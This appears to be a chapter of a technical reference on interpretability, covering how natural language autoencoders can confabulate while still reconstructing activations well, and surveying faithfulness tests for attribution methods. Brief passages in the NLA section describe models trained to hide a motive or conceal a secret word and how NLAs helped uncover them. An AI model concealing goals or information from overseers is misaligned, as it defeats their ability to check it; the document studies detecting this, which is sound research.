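*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 study in which Zhang and Turner tested how much an NLA depends on Claude's initial guesses. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another from guesses they had told Claude to make false. Claude then judged the claims in the descriptions of 1,000 new texts. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, though the word has a different meaning elsewhere in this reference.

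| Warm start | FVE before and after reinforcement learning | Claims true of the text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

As the first NLA got better at reconstructing activations, the share of its claims that were true fell by almost two thirds. The second NLA reconstructs activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims are false.

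Training removed text that didn't help reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner had Claude end every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. A false claim can remain because it carries information. Even when Claude was told to write falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on descriptions of the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true details may therefore account for most of the reconstruction accuracy.

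The study used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup. Zhang and Turner note that Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes true claims more often. About 64% of its claims about themes are true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details. Its FVE is lower, at 0.61, which is another sign that better reconstruction does not always come with more accurate explanations.

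Lek and colleagues found a similar problem in the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. However, a separate language model that saw only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. For example, one text gave the real name behind a singer's stage name. The description invented several wrong names, but they still showed that the sentence was about someone's real name.

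Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the words are true, as the loan network shows. Its activations were (0.8, 0.6) for the refused applicant and (0, 1) for the typical one. Suppose a verbaliser describes the first as "little debt, very settled" and the second as "deep in debt, not settled". A reconstructor trained on these descriptions learns to map each one back to the correct activations, so the FVE is 1 even though both descriptions are the opposite of the truth. The loss rewards any descriptions that the reconstructor can decode, whether or not their words have their usual meanings. The warm start and the penalty on style make a complete reversal unlikely, but they don't check individual claims.

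Claims about what an activation *does* are even less constrained. Šekrst and Geld imagine describing an activation as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the first part, in which case deleting the second part, or replacing it with a different purpose, would not affect the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims usually harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was noisy, and they tested only claims about the input text.

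Lek and colleagues identify another weakness in the loss. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible error for a description *z* is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}(z) \rVert$$

where **μ**(*z*) is the average of all the activations that *z* could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. "East or west" is true and rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, as is the average of all four. The description earns no reward. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help to remove the noise. "East or west" now helps, because it rules out north and south. In their tests, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for a Qwen model and from 78% to 61% for a Gemma model, with little change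 in usefulness. Most claims were still unsupported.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims by having a language model judge reward true statements and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague. The judge can check statements only against the text, so it can still miss false ones about the model's reasoning.

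### Finding information and finding causes

Even unreliable descriptions can give investigators useful leads. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and NLA descriptions mentioned the other language long before the answer began. These mentions led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses into English. In another test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

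NLAs can also reveal information that a model has but doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. It was usually more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used an NLA to describe how the activations of models trained to conceal a secret word differed from those of the original model. This method recovered the word for most of the models.

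But explaining a decision requires knowing which of this information made a difference. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

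Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result when they used NLA descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped much. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, better descriptions of a single activation won't solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues leave open another possibility, that the information is there but current tools fail to extract it.

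## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A reviewer has no true explanation to compare with, so they have to change the network or its input and check whether the explanation fits what happens. It makes sense to start with tests that need little computation and can rule out a whole attribution method, and to leave retraining and purpose-built models for later.

### Randomising the weights

Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers erases everything it has learned, so explanations of its outputs should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heat maps. They randomised image classifiers one layer at a time, starting with the one nearest the output, and compared each new heat map with the original using rank correlations and SSIM, an index that compares two images patch by patch.

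Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately.

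A related test randomises the training labels. A network trained on random labels can memorise them, but it learns nothing about how images relate to their true labels. If a method gives the same explanation for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the explanation can't reflect that relationship.

Later work showed that some researchers had been wrong to treat weight randomisation as the only criterion for accepting or rejecting a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too.

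Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that noise does well on the randomisation test. A program that returned new random numbers every time would get a near-perfect score, because its maps from before and after randomisation would be uncorrelated. They also noted that randomising only the layers near the output leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, a faithful map should give it no weight either before or after randomisation. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation test but matched the effects of covering parts of an image much better than gradients or Integrated Gradients did.

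Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages each map over about 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more disorderly the scores become:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

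Here *e* is the original map, *ê* is the map from the random network, and $p_i$ is the share of scores that fall into the *i*-th of several ranges. If the original scores split evenly between two ranges and the random network's scores split evenly among four, ξ doubles and *q* is 1. If both maps are pure noise, ξ is about the same for each, so *q* is about 0. None of the ten methods tested was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

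Researchers still use the test. *READ* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for video, includes a version that randomises all the weights at once. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that methods based on removing inputs reliably pass. But passing shows only that the explanation depends on the weights. If every sign in the table for the refused loan were reversed, the whole table would be wrong, but its scores would still change whenever the weights did.

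### Deletion and insertion

Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "wolf", and an attribution method ranks the photograph's regions by importance. A reviewer replaces the five top-ranked regions with a baseline, and the score falls by 0.50, to 0.40. Replacing five random regions instead lowers it by 0.35, to 0.55. Only the additional 0.15 drop supports the ranking, since replacing random regions accounts for the rest. One random set may be unusual, so the reviewer should draw many and report how often replacing the top-ranked regions lowers the score more.

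The full *deletion* test keeps removing inputs until none are left and plots the output after each step. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area under it is better. The *insertion* test starts from the baseline and restores the inputs in rank order, so a larger area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) and *READ* summarise the results as the insertion area minus the deletion area.

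The loan network shows why a reviewer should run both. These are the average heights of the curves for two rankings, measured by the margin between refusal and approval:

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, income, the other four | −1.33 | −0.40 | 0.93 |
| Debt, the other four, income | −1.47 | −0.80 | 0.67 |

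Deletion favours the ranking that puts income last. Once the debt is back at its typical value, neuron A is at zero and income has no further effect, so removing income early doesn't improve the ranking's score. Insertion favours putting income second, because restoring the low income after the high debt raises the margin by 0.8. Neither test is wrong; they disagree because they change the income at different levels of debt.

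*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applies both tests to 30 series of sales data. Removing inputs in attribution order damaged the forecasts more than removing them in random order, by an average of 0.217. In the insertion test, attribution order outperformed random order by an average of 0.271. Chance would rarely produce either result (*p* was about 0.00003 for deletion and 0.003 for insertion), and both held up when the researchers repeated the evaluation with five random choices of background data. The insertion result is weaker evidence despite its larger average, because it varied more from one series to another.

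For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time and measures how often the predicted class flips rather than how far its probability falls. If the test measured probability, according to the paper, a method called Value Zeroing should in theory do best, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing an input. More generally, an attribution method has an advantage in a test that removes inputs the same way it does. A reviewer checking occlusion scores made with grey patches should therefore remove inputs some other way.

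### Whether the inputs were enough and needed

*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency* are measured versions of the two checks for a short causal story. In the definitions by DeYoung and others that Sarpong and Commey give, comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the top inputs *R* are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those inputs remain:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

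High comprehensiveness is good, and low sufficiency is also good, despite the name. Suppose *R* is debt and income in the refused loan. The probability of refusal is 60% for the real application, 23% with typical debt and income, and 40% if only those two keep their actual values. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.60 − 0.23 = 0.37, and sufficiency is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The drop of 0.20 is enough to reverse the decision, so the reviewer should report the decision as well as the drop.

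Comprehensiveness, like occlusion, can miss backup causes. When either of two warning signs is enough for the decision, the reviewer has to remove both to see that they matter. The result also depends on how many inputs *R* includes. Looking instead for the smallest set of deletions that changes the decision avoids choosing that number in advance.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Like occlusion with grey patches, all these tests can give a network inputs unlike anything in its training data. The output may then fall because the input is damaged rather than because information is missing. Training doesn't determine what a network should do with a photograph full of holes or a review reduced to three words.

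Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a classifier can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network of the same design, trained on images altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and the original network's accuracy fell largely because it had not been trained on such images.

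A random control helps because random deletions also produce strange inputs, but they have to be strange in the same way as the inputs being tested. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph and retrained the classifier. It reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one rectangle. If a heat map highlights a solid patch, the reviewer should compare it with random patches of the same size, since removing almost any patch would lower accuracy more than removing scattered pixels.

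Researchers have proposed several ways to make the inputs more familiar:

- Replace the removed part with something more natural. Binder and colleagues used a blurred copy of the same region.
- Try more than one kind of removal. *READ* fills missing regions with the video clip's average and, in a separate test, drops them from the sequence altogether.
- Adapt the network to incomplete inputs by fine-tuning or retraining it. The risk is that the reviewer ends up testing a different network.
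- Train the network on incomplete inputs from the start, as Steerling-8B's developers did with masked tokens. This keeps the test on the original network, but only its developers can arrange it.

### When the replacement changes the verdict

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) varied how they changed the input text. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, and on sentiment in six other languages. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and changed the rest with an *intervention operator*. One operator deletes the lower-ranked tokens. Another, retrieval infill, replaces them with passages from other examples, after filtering out words that would give away the answer.

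They measure how much of the prediction survives with

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

where *s*(*x*) is the score for the full text, *s*(*r*) the score with only the top tokens intact, and *s*(∅) the score for an empty input. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive". With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, and an empty input gets 0.50. Retention is 0.22 ÷ 0.28, or 79%. They then repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. If the chosen words beat 46 of them, the *win rate* is 92%.

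Basu and Chakraborty take this as a sign of strong faithfulness, though for a single sentence the evidence is weaker than it sounds. By their own formula, the *p*-value is (1 + 4) ÷ (50 + 1), or about 0.10, which most researchers wouldn't count as statistically significant. Their main results are more secure because they cover up to 500 texts for each task. Here are some of the win rates for rankings based on attention, meaning how strongly the model's attention layers draw on each token:

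| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, short film reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |

In the first row, the same kind of explanation goes from excellent to worse than random when only the replacement changes. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but for most models it gave lower ones on long reviews. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators and treating a large gap as uncertainty about the result. That is sensible, but agreement between the operators doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because infill can introduce misleading evidence of its own and the two operators can share a bias.

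With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of English task, model and attribution method had win rates below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these *anti-faithful*, which is too strong for many of them, because nine are within five points of 50%, about the margin of error the paper gives for some similar results, and only two are below 40%. It is safer to conclude that about a third of the combinations showed no advantage over random tokens and that a few were clearly worse, neither of which the reviewer would have seen without a random baseline.

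Rewording the prompt also affected win rates, raising that of gradient scores from 14.7% to 68.6% for GPT-2 on one task. In three models, win rates had no detectable correlation with how well the chosen words matched those that people had marked as important, so a ranking that looks right to a person is no more likely to do well on this test.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a general test called *ROAR*, for "remove and retrain". The tester ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking makes accuracy fall faster. Hooker and colleagues trained 1,350 networks, five for each combination of 18 methods, five levels of removal and three datasets.

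The first check of the test used artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs were informative. The inputs were ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones on top, and removed from the top down. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the useless 75% had been removed and the informative inputs began to be removed too.

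In ROAR tests on real photographs, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Averaging noisy scores, as SmoothGrad does, did worse than using a single estimate, but squaring the scores before averaging them did much better. For a time, many researchers used ROAR to compare attribution methods.

Song and colleagues later showed that a method can improve its ROAR score without being any more faithful. They blurred finished heat maps with a standard filter, which had no access to the network and so couldn't add information about how it worked. Blurring still improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's faults. When a map is blurred, the test removes solid patches instead of scattered pixels, and a retrained network has more trouble making up for a missing patch.

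A small example, adapted from one of their proofs, shows the underlying problem. Suppose an input has two independent parts, and the correct label always equals the first. A badly trained network uses only the second part, so a faithful explanation ranks that part on top. ROAR removes it, and the new network learns to use the first part and reaches perfect accuracy, which gives the faithful explanation the worst possible score. An explanation that always named the first part would get the best score without reference to the network. ROAR tests whether a ranking finds information that some network could use, rather than the information this network used. It is therefore reasonable for studying a dataset but poorly suited to checking an explanation of a single decision.

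### Models with known reasons

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by designing a task so that they know in advance what a faithful explanation should show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* did this with images that contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so faithful heat maps should highlight a different part of the same image for each network. Both methods in the comparison produced maps that differed in this way.

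*AllotNet* (2026), which models how people judge who should receive humanitarian aid, applies the idea to criteria instead of pixels. It generated artificial people who gave known weights to seven criteria, trained a model on their choices, and compared the weights the model recovered with the planted ones. The pass mark, set before training, was a rank correlation of at least 0.85 and the same top three criteria. Swapping the fourth and sixth criteria would give a correlation of 0.86 and pass, while swapping the fourth and seventh would give 0.68 and fail. Setting the mark beforehand stops developers from choosing a standard that their result happens to meet.

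Planting an answer in the data doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. A network that should recognise a cup may rely on the saucer, and a map that highlights the saucer would then be faithful but score poorly. To be certain what the network uses, researchers have to set its weights by hand, as in the loan example, or know its mechanism in some other way. Researchers used the artificial network that computes absolute values in this way to find a false feature in a transcoder. Such networks are small, though, and a method that works on them may fail on a large one. Failure on a small network is more informative than success, because a method that can't find a simple reason researchers already know deserves little trust when the reason is unknown.

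### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues gave a definition of faithfulness in August 2026 that brings together what these tests measure. An attribution is faithful with respect to a given network, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

- *Agreement*: the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance.
- *Validity*: the network's training included the changed inputs or activations, or explicitly prepared the network for them.

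In the stronger definition that Madsen and colleagues use for models that are interpretable by design, agreement becomes

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat\Delta \ell_y| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit and $\hat\Delta \ell_y$ is the change the scores predict before anyone runs the altered input. Applying the same test to the margin of the refused loan gives:

| Inputs reset to typical | Observed fall | Predicted by Shapley values | Predicted by occlusion |
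|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Income | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Debt and income | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| All six | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, occlusion is faithful when the reviewer resets debt or income alone, and Shapley values are faithful when the reviewer resets both. A claim that an attribution is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the interventions. The last row is not evidence for Shapley values, because they add up to the total by construction. Sarpong and Commey likewise note that complete methods trivially pass any test that only checks the sum.

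Validity holds here if typical debts and incomes are common in the training data. A grey patch usually violates it, so a network's response to one is hard to interpret. The condition is strict, and few networks outside Madsen and colleagues' design are guaranteed to meet it. With an ordinary network, the best a reviewer can do is choose changes that produce realistic inputs. The impossibility theorem for complete and linear scores suggests that even an attribution that meets both conditions for resets may be useless for predicting the effect of a small rise in income.

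### Choosing which tests to run

Researchers have proposed too many tests to run them all. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) collected tests from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. They also distinguish five levels by what a test needs: only the explanation and the input; the network's outputs or activations; changes to the input; changes to the network; or a special set-up in which the reasons for the network's decisions are known.

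Only the first three levels provide evidence about a particular explanation where it is used. The other two, which include weight randomisation, ROAR and planted answers, assess a method in general. A bank choosing attribution software should look for results from all five levels, but someone reviewing one refused loan needs tests on that application and that network.

Dembinsky and colleagues advise choosing tests based on the type of explanation and the property that matters most, and testing faithfulness when in doubt. They recommend running several complementary tests with different reasonable settings. Few tests have an agreed passing score, so they also suggest comparing the results with those for random or very simple explanations.

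In their review, they warn about two popular practices. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a known answer, but that answer is often what people marked as important. The comparison then measures plausibility and penalises a faithful explanation of a network that reasons badly. The second practice is building explanations to do well on a test, which means that test is no longer an independent check. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does this by optimising rankings directly for the insertion and deletion areas. A reviewer should check such rankings with a different test.

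Only two of the 41 groups had direct support in the literature for explanations in words. When a fixed template only puts scores into words, Dembinsky and colleagues suggest testing the scores instead of the text. Testing the scores isn't enough when a narrative adds claims with "because" or "therefore", since the scores don't contain those claims.

### Testing a narrative sentence by sentence

A reviewer can test a narrative by turning each causal sentence into a prediction about an intervention and then carrying out the intervention. It is best to write down all the predictions first, so that the results can't influence how the reviewer reads the sentences. For the refused loan, where the margin is +0.4, the test might look like this:

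| Sentence | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The refusal depended on the high debt." | With typical debt, the network approves. | The margin is −1.2. True. |
| "High debt and low income were enough for a refusal." | With the other four inputs typical, the network still refuses. | The margin is −0.4. False. |
| "The low income counted only because the debt was high." | With typical debt, resetting the income changes nothing. | The margin doesn't change. True. |
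| "The debt acted through neuron A." | With A fixed at 0.8, resetting the debt changes nothing. | The margin stays at +0.4. True. |
| "Savings played no part." | Resetting the savings changes nothing. | The margin falls by 0.2. False, though the network still refuses. |

Rank, sign and value checks can't show whether a claim like the third sentence is true. That sentence is false for the second loan network, where resetting the income lowers the margin by 0.4 regardless of the debt.

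Some sentences don't lead to any prediction. "The model carefully weighed the applicant's finances" fits every possible result, so the writer should replace it with a specific claim or delete it. Vague terms should be defined with a number before the test. For example, "savings had little effect" is true if "little" means a change of less than 0.3 in the margin, but false if it means less than 0.1.

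As when testing scores, the reviewer should use realistic values, try more than one replacement, and make a similar change to something the narrative doesn't mention. Suppose a narrative attributes the answer "wolf" to snow, and replacing the snow with grass changes the answer. If replacing the sky with a different sky also changes the answer, the network may be reacting to any edit of the photograph.

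Every sentence in a narrative can pass its test even though the narrative leaves out a cause. The imaginary diagnosis that cited the patient's age was correct about age but omitted the doctor's note. A sufficiency test can reveal an omission that affects the decision. If there are too many unmentioned inputs to test one by one, the reviewer can reset them in large groups and then search within any group that affects the decision. This search can miss causes, because a group with no effect may still contain causes that cancel each other out or have backups.

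This procedure is stricter than asking an observer to predict a model's answers from its self-explanation, because an observer can use general knowledge to fill the gaps in a bad explanation. It also takes more work. A bank could apply it to a sample of its letters and to any letter an applicant disputes.

The right test depends on what the explanation claims:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The scores depend on what the network learned. | Randomise all the weights and compare the scores. |
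| These inputs mattered more than others. | Delete and insert them, using matched random sets and at least two kinds of replacement. |
| These inputs were needed, or were enough. | Measure comprehensiveness or sufficiency, and report whether the decision changed. |
| These inputs contain information useful for the task. | Remove them and retrain. |
| The method can find the real reasons. | Try it on a network whose reasons are known. |
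| Changing this input would lower the output by 0.3. | Make a realistic change and compare the result with the prediction. |
| A affected the decision through B. | Change A while holding B fixed. |
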